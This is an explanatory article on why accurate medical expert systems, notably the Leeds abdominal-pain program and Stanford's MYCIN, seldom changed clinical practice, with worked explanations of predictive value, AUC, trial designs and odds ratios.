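# Why accurate medical expert systems repeatedly failed to change clinical practice

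## From a correct diagnosis by computer to a better outcome

A medical expert system is a computer program that advises on diagnosis or treatment by reasoning from a knowledge base, a store of facts and weights that people have written into it, often as if–then rules or as profiles that link each disease to its usual findings. Researchers began building such systems in the early 1970s, and several equaled or outperformed doctors in published tests, but few doctors used them. Some fifteen years after their 1978 survey of the field, Szolovits and Pauker were still optimistic in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, but they called the spread and use of the programs "minuscule".

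Clinical decision support is a wider category that includes any software that gives a clinician advice, reminders or warnings about a particular patient, even an allergy warning on a prescribing screen. In the traditional arrangement described in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, the software matches the patient's characteristics against a knowledge base and presents an assessment to the clinician, who makes the decision.

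These programs differ mainly in where their knowledge comes from, and *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* classifies the AI in that specialty the same way. In a rule-based system, people write the logic themselves, as they did for MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on serious infections. People can inspect this logic, but *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is also fixed and handles the large amount of changing data from a hospital patient poorly. A statistical system combines a few measurements, such as age and blood pressure, into a probability, using weights that researchers have estimated from earlier patients. Image-reading software learns from examples. Developers supply scans that experts have labelled as positive or negative and adjust the model until its output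 agrees with the labels. A large language model learns from text, and it can answer questions and comment on a case in ordinary language without anyone listing the possible answers beforehand. Strictly, only programs whose knowledge people encoded are expert systems, but all these programs have to be used in the same clinical settings before they can help patients.

### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test or program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag. One tends to rise as the other falls, because most programs produce a score and somebody has to choose the cutoff at which a patient counts as positive. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The test was the blood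 level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland. Raising the cutoff from 0.08 to 0.15 lowered the sensitivity for clinically significant cancer from 98% to 72% and raised the specificity from 16% to 57%.

A doctor who sees a warning wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 2% of 1,000 patients have the disease, a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag about 18 of the 20 who have it and 98 of the 980 who don't, for a positive predictive value of about 16%.

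| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The program catches 18 of the 20 sick patients and raises 98 false alarms, so the positive predictive value is 18/116, or about 16%. If 20% of the patients had the disease, the same program would produce 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, and the value would be 69%. In general:

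Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease. A program can therefore perform well in a specialist hospital, where many patients have the condition, and produce mostly false alarms in general practice.

Doctors often get this calculation wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 hospital physicians eight problems of this type. On the prostate cancer problem, 80% answered incorrectly, and on one about a Covid test, 93% did. The physicians did not score significantly better than a comparison group of students, although specialists and senior doctors outscored juniors. The sample was small, and the problems used percentages, which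 people find harder than counts of patients. However, clinical information material usually gives such figures as percentages.

Published studies of newer programs often lead with the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cutoff. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, a program can have an excellent AUC and still give misleading risk estimates. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's AUC was 0.91 in 894 women. It would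 still be 0.91 if every estimated risk were divided by 100, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear safe.

The AUC also does not account for how harmful mistakes are. For the ovarian model, doctors often use a cutoff of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for every malignant tumour that gets the right operation. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a medical judgement, and Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value is high enough by itself to make a model "useful".

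### The steps between a right answer and a benefit

Coiera (2019), in *The Last Mile*, describes a long chain of events between technical performance and clinical outcome, in which success at an early stage is necessary but does not guarantee success later. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* describes the same kind of chain for electronic records. A clinician uses the system, retrieves information, makes a decision and starts a process such as ordering a drug, after which the patient's health may change.

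Before a diagnostic program can help, someone has to enter the patient's findings, and with the early systems this was usually the doctor. Szolovits and Pauker complained that clinicians had to re-enter the same patient's data for each program, in a different format and vocabulary. The clinician then has to consult the program before making a decision. Szolovits and Pauker argued that advice should appear as the doctor chooses a therapy and writes the orders, without interrupting the work.

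Next, the program must be right in a case where the clinician would have been wrong. This requirement is easy to overlook because a program can score very highly on cases that doctors would get right anyway. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of software that spots misplaced breathing tubes on chest X-rays. Intensive care staff already do this quickly and well, so even correct alerts would give them more to check, with little benefit.

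The clinician then has to accept the advice. In a trial by Wright and colleagues, summarised in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a program identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as standard care, yet clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts. Clinicians may know of a patient's preferences, or of another illness, that the program has no record of, so a low acceptance rate does not prove that they were stubborn.

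Finally, an effective treatment has to be available. A test that is 99% accurate may do nothing for patients without one, as *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* points out. Vinnakota and colleagues give the example of an alert that a patient in intensive care will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. If the patient looks well and nurses already take hourly readings, there may be nothing more to do, however accurate the prediction. More diagnosis can even be unwelcome. Coiera gives the example of thyroid cancer, which doctors already overdiagnose and overtreat, so software that finds more of it addresses the wrong problem.

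Even an accurate program can leave most of doctors' errors uncorrected, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the program is right and the doctor wrong in 100. If doctors consult it in 30% of cases, they see its advice for 30 of those 100, and if they follow it in half of those, it corrects 15 diagnoses.

Wrong advice will also lead doctors to abandon some correct diagnoses. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that in another 50 patients the doctor is right and the program wrong, and that doctors consult it about 15 of them and accept its advice in 5. The net gain is 10 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. In a head-to-head test on the same patients, the program would have been five percentage points more accurate than the doctors, but in the clinic it raises their accuracy by only one point. If the right diagnosis changes the treatment for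 half of those ten patients, and the new treatment helps two of the five, then two patients in 1,000 are better off. A trial would need very many patients to detect that benefit.

On these figures, a better program that was right in 120 of the cases the doctors got wrong would correct 18 diagnoses rather than 15. Doubling the rate of consultation instead would correct 30, but it would also double the number of correct diagnoses changed to wrong ones. This calculation assumes that doctors consult the program equally often whether they are right or wrong. In practice, the result could be better or worse, because doctors who ask for help only in doubtful cases benefit more from each consultation, while those who are confidently mistaken may never ask.

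### Process outcomes and patient outcomes

Researchers can measure a program's effect at different points along this chain. A process outcome measures what clinicians did, such as the diagnosis they recorded or the drug they prescribed. A patient outcome measures what happened to the patient, such as recovery, complications or death.

Process outcomes, which are quicker to collect and easier to change than health outcomes, dominate the literature. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies of bedside imaging software. Thirteen reported process outcomes and none measured patients' health, although some had enrolled thousands of people. Taj and colleagues found nine studies in which AI advice was in live use in general adult medicine. Processes improved fairly consistently, and four of the studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four had not assigned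 patients at random. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies published up to the end of 2025. Two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither demonstrated a benefit.

The value of a process outcome depends on how well its link to patients' health is established. If earlier trials have shown that a drug prevents strokes in a certain group of patients, a program that gets more of that group onto the drug has very probably done good. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* therefore asks researchers to specify in advance which changes in treatment they expect to benefit patients, since a count of all changes would mix useful ones with useless ones. When nobody knows whether acting on the extra diagnoses helps patients, a process outcome cannot show whether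 the program does.

### What each type of study can establish

In a vignette study, researchers give the same written patient cases to doctors, to a program, or to both. If they show the program's advice to a random subset of the doctors, they can also learn whether it changes their answers. But whoever wrote the case has already gathered the findings and chosen which to mention, and the doctors have no other patients waiting. Researchers can therefore learn little from a good result about data entry or everyday consultations, and nothing about whether patients recover.

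Retrospective studies run a program on the stored records of real patients. This tests it on messy, real cases, especially when the records come from a different hospital than the development data. However, nobody treating those patients saw the output. Taj and colleagues note that such a study can establish that a signal exists in the data, but not that showing the signal to a physician changes what the physician does.

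A before-and-after study compares care before and after a clinic installs a program. It captures real use, but staff, guidelines and the mix of patients also change over time. Jain and colleagues describe a study by Herter and colleagues in which treatment success for urinary infections rose from 75% to 80% after practices began using a decision support program. Although the study had comparison practices, Jain and colleagues rated its risk of bias as serious because the groups may have differed in other ways and conditions changed over time.

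A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the program. With enough patients, the two groups will be alike in everything else, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to the program and how staff used it. But when a program advises doctors, a doctor who learns something from it may apply that knowledge to patients in the comparison group. Trialists call this contamination, and it makes the program look less effective than it is.

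The common remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole wards, clinics or hospitals. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) advises using this design only when necessary. Patients at the same clinic resemble each other, so each additional patient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many patients. If staff recruit patients after learning which group their clinic is in, they may also choose different kinds of patients, which can bias the result in either direction.

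### Reading an odds ratio

Trials often report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Yao and colleagues' cluster-randomised trial, included in Jain and colleagues' review, tested software that checks heart tracings for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Clinicians newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients with the software and 1.6% without it. The odds were 0.021/0.979 and 0.016/0.984, which gives a ratio of 1.32.

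The 95% confidence interval around that figure ran from 1.01 to 1.61. Roughly, these are the values that fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true value. The whole interval lies above 1, if only just, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research* (D'Arrigo, Gori and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting the absolute difference as well. In this trial, the 32% rise in the odds amounted to only five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The paper adds that an odds ratio approximates the ratio of the two risks only when the event is uncommon, below about 10%, and exaggerates the difference when the event is more common.

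When the interval around an odds ratio includes 1, the data are consistent with an effect in either direction. Boustani and colleagues tested a program that searches medical records for signs of dementia. Used alone, it gave an odds ratio for new diagnoses of 0.84, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.11, so it could have led to a sizeable fall in diagnoses or a small rise. In a trial of asthma software by Seol and colleagues, 12% of the children whose doctors had the software had an attack, compared with 15% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.82, but with only 184 children in the trial, the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.96, so the software could have cut the odds of an attack by more than half or nearly doubled them.

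## The Leeds program for abdominal pain, 1972 to the 1990s

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built one of the first diagnostic programs that hospitals used. It dealt with acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began no more than a week before the patient sought care. About half of hospital patients with such pain have non-specific abdominal pain, which usually goes away without anyone finding a cause. Others have appendicitis or another condition that needs an urgent operation. Surgeons who operate too readily remove healthy appendices, but if they wait too long, an inflamed appendix can perforate (burst). *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) gives a death rate of 1.7% when the appendix has perforated and 0.3% when it has not.

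De Dombal chose abdominal pain partly because it suited a computer. Seven diagnoses covered more than 95% of the patients on his unit, doctors usually reached them from symptoms and a physical examination, and an operation often showed which diagnosis had been right.

### How the program calculated a diagnosis

A doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a printed form with about 36 items, such as where the pain began and whether the abdomen was rigid. In the early years, a research assistant then typed the answers into the computer. The program compared them with the records of earlier patients and printed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the team had first checked whether different doctors interpreted each item in the same way. The team dropped items on which doctors disagreed widely and wrote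 exact definitions for the rest.

The program used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For a single disease it can be written with odds:

Odds after a finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it. If 60% of patients with appendicitis have a certain sign and 15% of other patients do, the ratio is 4. If one patient in four has appendicitis, the odds are 1 to 3. The sign raises them to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. A second finding with the same ratio raises them to 16 to 3, a probability of 16/19, or about 84%.

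The program made the equivalent calculation for all seven diagnoses together:

P(D given the findings) = P(D) × P(f₁ given D) × … × P(fₙ given D) ÷ the sum of the same product over all seven diagnoses

Here P(D) is the share of earlier patients who had diagnosis D, and P(f₁ given D) is the share of those patients who had the first finding.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the findings are independent within each diagnosis. Among patients with appendicitis, for instance, those with the first finding must be no more likely than the rest to have the second. Findings often aren't independent, because one inflamed organ can cause both tenderness and rigidity. If the second finding in the example always accompanied the first, it would add no information, and the correct probability would be 57% rather than 84%. Liu and colleagues call this error double counting and note that it makes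 predictions overoptimistic. But the team started with the records of 600 patients, far too few to estimate the frequency of every combination of findings.

Double counting can inflate the probability of the top diagnosis without changing which diagnosis ranks first. The Leeds trials scored the program on its top diagnosis, so it could do well even if a printed probability of 84% was too high.

Collecting patient records took a long time, so several researchers at the time proposed asking clinicians to estimate the frequencies. In a companion study, de Dombal's team ran the program with clinicians' estimates instead of recorded data. According to Hasman, its performance fell significantly, and the team concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary. The result suggested that expert systems could have the same problem, because their builders often took the weights from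 specialists' judgement.

### The first trials in Leeds

In 1971 the team tested the program on 304 patients in a surgical unit at Leeds General Infirmary. They entered what the registrar, a surgeon in training, had found on first seeing each patient, and did not show the program's results to the doctors in charge. The program's leading diagnosis matched the final diagnosis in 279 patients (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%).

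Most of the difference came from patients with non-specific pain and patients with appendicitis. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 people who had non-specific pain, and the program did so in six. The program also recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the doctors recognised 75.

The comparison favoured the doctors in some ways. The senior doctor often saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted as program failures eight patients whose conditions were not on the program's list and two for whom the doctors could not agree on what to enter. However, the developers were testing their own program in their own hospital. Because the doctors did not see its output, the trial could not show whether its advice would change their decisions.

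The work continued until August 1972. In a follow-up published in 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that, across 552 patients, the program was 91.5% accurate and the senior doctors were 81.2% accurate. The doctors also improved during the trial. The proportion of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations became much rarer. Both rates rose back towards their earlier levels after the trial closed. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of preparing information for the computer.

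The next test took place in the accident and emergency department of the same hospital, where less experienced doctors saw patients earlier in their illness. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, followed 1,196 patients. Doctors filled in a structured form and made a diagnosis before the computer analysed the case. They received regular feedback on their own performance and the computer's. Their accuracy for surgical disorders rose from 40% before the study to 61%, against 69.9% for the computer. The proportion of patients they sent home without ill effects rose from 20% to 39%. Because the doctors made each diagnosis first, the computer's advice on that patient cannot explain the improvement. The form and the feedback are more likely causes. Across all 1,196 patients, many of whom had gynaecological or other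 conditions outside the program's range, the computer's accuracy was 65%, about the same as the doctors'.

### The eight-hospital study

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop computers and drew on the records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a test of the program in eight English hospitals with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The study compared a baseline period, usually about a year before installation, with a later test period.

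| | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Patients who died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The first four changes were large. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant (p = 0.34); chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three. But perforation is itself a harm, so the study did record a better patient outcome as well as better diagnoses.

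Adams and colleagues reported that the computer was used in 75.1% of possible cases, although their own counts give 74.1%. Of the 12,662 patients in the test period, 7,757 counted as possible cases because the study's design encouraged doctors to consult the computer for them. Doctors ran the program themselves in 3,451 of these cases (44.5%), and a research assistant ran it in another 2,298.

### Whether the form or the computer helped

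The eight-hospital study was a before-and-after comparison. Adams and colleagues found that the patients in the two periods were similar in age, sex and diagnosis. Diagnostic accuracy improved in every hospital that had baseline figures, so a coincidental local change is an unlikely explanation. But along with the program, every hospital acquired a project leader, a new form and researchers who checked the doctors' diagnoses, and all of these could have improved care.

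Part of the gain in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The study counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded none fell from 14% to 2%. If about two thirds of these additional diagnoses were correct, they would account for roughly eight of the twenty percentage points gained. A form with a space for the diagnosis could have produced this part of the gain without a computer.

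In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to measure the separate effects of the forms, the computer and feedback to doctors on their own performance. They divided 112 doctors into groups that used forms alone, forms with a computer, forms with feedback, or all three. Accuracy rose from 45.7% at baseline to 56.7% with forms alone and to 64.8% with forms and a computer. Doctors who had all three averaged at least 68% in every hospital. The team estimated from a statistical analysis that the forms and the computers contributed about equally.

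Friedman and Wyatt later reanalyzed the same study and divided the credit very differently. According to Liu and colleagues, who include Wyatt, they split the 27% improvement six months after installation into 14% from the forms, 13% from monthly feedback and 1% from the computer's advice (these add up to 28%, presumably because of rounding). Liu and colleagues caution that the eight hospitals had followed different designs, so neither division of the credit is secure.

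According to Liu and colleagues, a trial that Wellwood and colleagues published in 1992 randomised 40 doctors, who saw 5,193 patients, to four groups. Doctors with no aid admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital. Those with forms admitted 38.2%, those with forms and the computer 38.5%, and those with forms, the computer and monthly feedback 34.2%.

The group with no aid was probably not randomised, however. It contained 1,610 patients, of whom doctors admitted 689. Adams and colleagues had recorded nearly the same figures, 1,611 patients and 689 admissions, at Whipps Cross, the London hospital where Wellwood worked, in the period before the system was installed. The other three groups total 3,583 patients, exactly the number in that hospital's test period. The comparison with unaided doctors therefore appears to be another before-and-after comparison.

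The comparison between forms alone and forms with the computer does not depend on that group, and it shows almost no difference in admissions. Perforations occurred in 12 of 1,598 patients with forms alone and 6 of 986 with forms and the computer, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Doctors had the computer's output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of eligible cases, so the trial could have missed a useful effect on those who read it. Doctors who had only the forms used them more readily, completing them for 65% of eligible patients.

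Evidence from Bangour, a hospital in Scotland, also favours the form. The first doctors' accuracy rose from 55% to 77%, although the computer's results came back too late to contribute much. More recently, *Computer-generated structured electronic medical records are preferable to conventional medical records* compared structured and conventional notes on patients with acute abdominal pain. The structured notes were of better quality and easier to read, but it remained a hypothesis that they would also shorten delays in treatment.

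### De Dombal's case for the computer

De Dombal's team compared the computer to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard, and he never claimed that it should make the diagnosis. Adams and colleagues, including de Dombal, wrote that it would be "facile" to credit the whole improvement to the computer. They thought the whole package had motivated inexperienced doctors to work carefully.

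De Dombal did maintain that computer support was worth providing. *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* (De Dombal, 1990) drew on studies of nearly 100,000 patients, including a European project that, according to Hasman, involved hospitals in 19 countries. In that project the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 48% to 66%. Hospitals where a senior doctor made the first assessment tended to gain little, as one would expect if the program mainly made up for inexperience.

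Long-term use provides the best evidence that the computer mattered. Some hospitals, including Airedale in Yorkshire, made the program part of routine care and kept their improvements for years. When the computer was unavailable, the rates of perforation and unnecessary operations rose back towards their old levels, even though doctors were still filling in the forms. That is hard to explain if the forms alone produced the improvements. But nobody had assigned these periods at random, and feedback and general interest in the project may have lapsed at the same time.

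*Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared forms, live computer advice and computer-based teaching for inexperienced staff in one urban and one rural hospital. Computer-based teaching was also effective, which supports de Dombal's belief in the computer but weakens the case for consulting it about every patient.

In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) accepted that patients had fared better where hospitals introduced the system, but he judged the trials biased and poorly designed and the computer less accurate than clinicians. He urged researchers to concentrate on structured records and feedback. His own trial of a different program also had serious faults. Doctors made little use of the forms and the computer, and he left out patients who never received a definite diagnosis.

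The evidence for the package as a whole is stronger than the evidence for the computer's advice alone. The advice may have added several percentage points to junior doctors' accuracy, as Adams and colleagues found, or almost nothing, as Friedman and Wyatt calculated. No trial randomised enough doctors to show whether it prevented perforations or deaths.

### Accuracy in other hospitals

In the eight-hospital study, the program's leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases with a known result, compared with 91.8% in the first Leeds trial. The figure rises to just over 70% when it includes patients whom doctors had not entered because the diagnosis seemed obvious. The first doctors to see the patients were right in 65.3% of all cases in the test period, so in many cases the program could add little to their diagnoses. Adams and colleagues pointed out that registrars had examined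 the patients in the first Leeds trial, while more junior doctors examined them in the eight-hospital study.

The program did worse at other hospitals. When Kirkeby and Risø tested a slightly modified version in rural Norway, it diagnosed 53% of 77 patients correctly, while doctors diagnosed 65% correctly. It could not classify 18% of the patients, compared with 3% in Leeds.

The same pattern appears across computer programs and scoring systems for abdominal pain. Liu and colleagues compared the tools' diagnostic odds ratios for appendicitis, meaning the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed as when they tested it at an independent centre. It was three times as high when developers did the testing as when others did. In the 13 studies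 that directly compared the tools with unaided doctors, the tools produced fewer false alarms but may have missed more cases of appendicitis.

Hasman describes two ways the calculation could go wrong at another hospital. First, the mix of patients could differ. If family doctors sent more people with minor complaints, the odds of appendicitis before any findings might be 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 3. The two findings from the earlier example would then give odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, while a program with the Leeds figures would still print 84%. Second, doctors elsewhere might use a word such as "rigidity" for a milder sign, and then the stored frequencies would no longer apply. Hasman considered this potentially dangerous and noted that doctors at new sites needed training before they could use the program well.

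### Why it did not become routine

Adams and colleagues recommended wider use in the National Health Service, and 94.3% of the users who answered their survey agreed. Three years later Sutton described computer diagnosis of abdominal pain as "little used".

The best-documented obstacle is time. In Wellwood's trial, doctors spent an average of five minutes on the computer and three on the form, and they skipped the program when they were overworked or thought the case easy. Hasman considered five minutes far too long for a doctor with 15 to 20 patients a day. In the survey by Adams and colleagues, 30.3% of respondents said the system was time-consuming when they were busy. Staff had to record the same findings twice, first on paper and then on a slow machine. At one of the eight hospitals, Clifford and colleagues saw use fall from 64% to 10% as interest faded.

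The program's narrow scope made the effort harder to justify. Doctors had to learn and keep up a habit that applied to only one complaint, and Hasman reports that attempts to add gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed.

Cost is a weaker explanation. The equipment cost £2,500 per hospital plus £500 a year, and some hospitals also had a part-time assistant, who cost about £3,000 a year. Adams and colleagues estimated direct savings of £210,000 over two years, well above those costs for eight hospitals. But they acknowledged that the freed beds and staff might stand idle, so a hospital might not have realized the savings. A paper form also cost far less than the computer. Liu and colleagues calculated that the form would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective, assuming the two had similar effects.

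Other explanations are conjecture. Hostility to computers probably played some part, but only four of the 76 doctors who answered the survey objected on principle, though people who had refused to use the system may have been less likely to reply. Hasman suggests that doctors saw no reason to check diagnoses they were already sure of. His evidence comes from a different program, for treating fractures, where junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right in fewer than 60% of cases. If doctors treating abdominal pain were equally overconfident, they would not have used the computer in some of the cases where they most needed it.

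Few hospitals were using the program in 1989. De Dombal's death in 1995 slowed further research, and CT scanning later gave surgeons another way to confirm appendicitis, but both came too late to explain the low use.

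## MYCIN and its successors, 1972 to the mid-1980s

Unlike the Leeds program, which took its numbers from patients' records, MYCIN relied mainly on the judgement of specialists. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues at Stanford University began to develop it in 1972. MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, first bacterial infections of the blood and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to start treating such infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so they need drugs that cover the likely causes without exposing the patient to unnecessary side effects.

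### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN's knowledge base consisted mostly of if–then rules. In plain English, one of them was:

*If the organism is round, grows in chains and keeps the violet dye in a Gram stain, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.*

The program used backward chaining, which means it started from a goal and worked back to the facts it needed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) gives an example of a starting rule: if an organism requires treatment, find the best treatment. To settle the "if" part, the program looked for rules that could identify an organism, such as the streptococcus rule, which needed the organism's shape, growth pattern and stain. If other rules could supply a missing fact, the program tried them next. Otherwise, it asked the doctor.

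This method kept the questions relevant. Doctors could usually answer in one or two words, so MYCIN did not have to interpret ordinary English. But *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* acknowledges that doctors could not volunteer information. A doctor who already knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it.

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to learn the reason for the program's question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) argued that doctors would be more likely to accept a program that could explain itself. Clancey later pointed out, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, that the rules left out the models of disease on which the specialists had based them. For instance, a rule against giving tetracycline to young children works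 without mentioning that the drug damages growing teeth, so a doctor who asked for the reason would only see the rule again.

### Certainty factors

The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999) describes it as how much the evidence increases an expert's belief in the conclusion, minus how much it increases the expert's disbelief. It is not a probability. If the probability of streptococcus is 0.7, the probability of something else must be 0.3, but a specialist who gave the rule 0.7 did not necessarily think that the same evidence counted 0.3 against streptococcus.

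When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors, a and b:

Combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the second rule closes half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. If a rule's conditions were uncertain, the program multiplied the rule's factor by their certainty, so a factor of 0.5 and a certainty of 0.6 gave 0.3.

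This formula can double count evidence, as the Leeds calculation could. Ten rules with factors of only 0.2 combine to 0.89, even if all ten depend on the same underlying fact. Shortliffe and Buchanan had adopted certainty factors partly because they thought Bayes' rule became unworkable in any realistic system. Wyatt cites the Leeds program as evidence against this view, but that program had to choose among only seven diagnoses, while MYCIN's list contained 120 organisms. Wyatt's stronger objection is that since 1988 programs have been able to calculate exact probabilities for networks of linked findings, which removed much of the reason for certainty factors.

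### The blinded evaluation

An early test of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but the test was not blinded, and the specialist judges disagreed about the best treatments. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore designed a blinded test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student. The human participants could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment the hospital's doctors had given, which made ten prescriptions for each case.

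Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a specialist considered it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
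|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

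MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. Although the differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant (p < 0.01), that result covers the whole group, including the student and the resident, so it does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

The judges often disagreed with one another, so the 65% is not an accuracy rate either. The faculty specialists averaged only 55.5%, although three of them would have qualified as judges. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four judges had made the same choice, while the other four wanted to add a second antibiotic and rated MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

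The most useful way to judge what MYCIN could have contributed is to compare it with the treatment actually given. The hospital's doctors had covered the treatable organism in all ten cases, and most judges approved of their treatment in seven, the same number as for MYCIN. But the doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN might therefore have spared patients some side effects, but there were no missed infections for it to correct.

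Ten cases are also too few to reveal uncommon errors. A program that missed a treatable organism in one case in four would have about a 6% chance of getting through ten cases without a miss. The 800 ratings do not solve this problem, because they all concern the same ten patients. Yu and colleagues acknowledged the small number and noted that the team had tried the program on several hundred other cases. They left open whether doctors would accept MYCIN's advice and whether patients would benefit from it.

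In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey list seven things to demonstrate about a consultation system: that doctors need it, it performs like an expert, it is usable, doctors accept it, it changes treatment, it improves patients' health and it is worth the cost. They knew of no system that had passed all seven tests, and researchers had assessed most systems only on whether they performed like an expert.

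### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, another retrospective by its developers, they never did, and they stopped work on its knowledge base in 1978, a year before the blinded evaluation was published.

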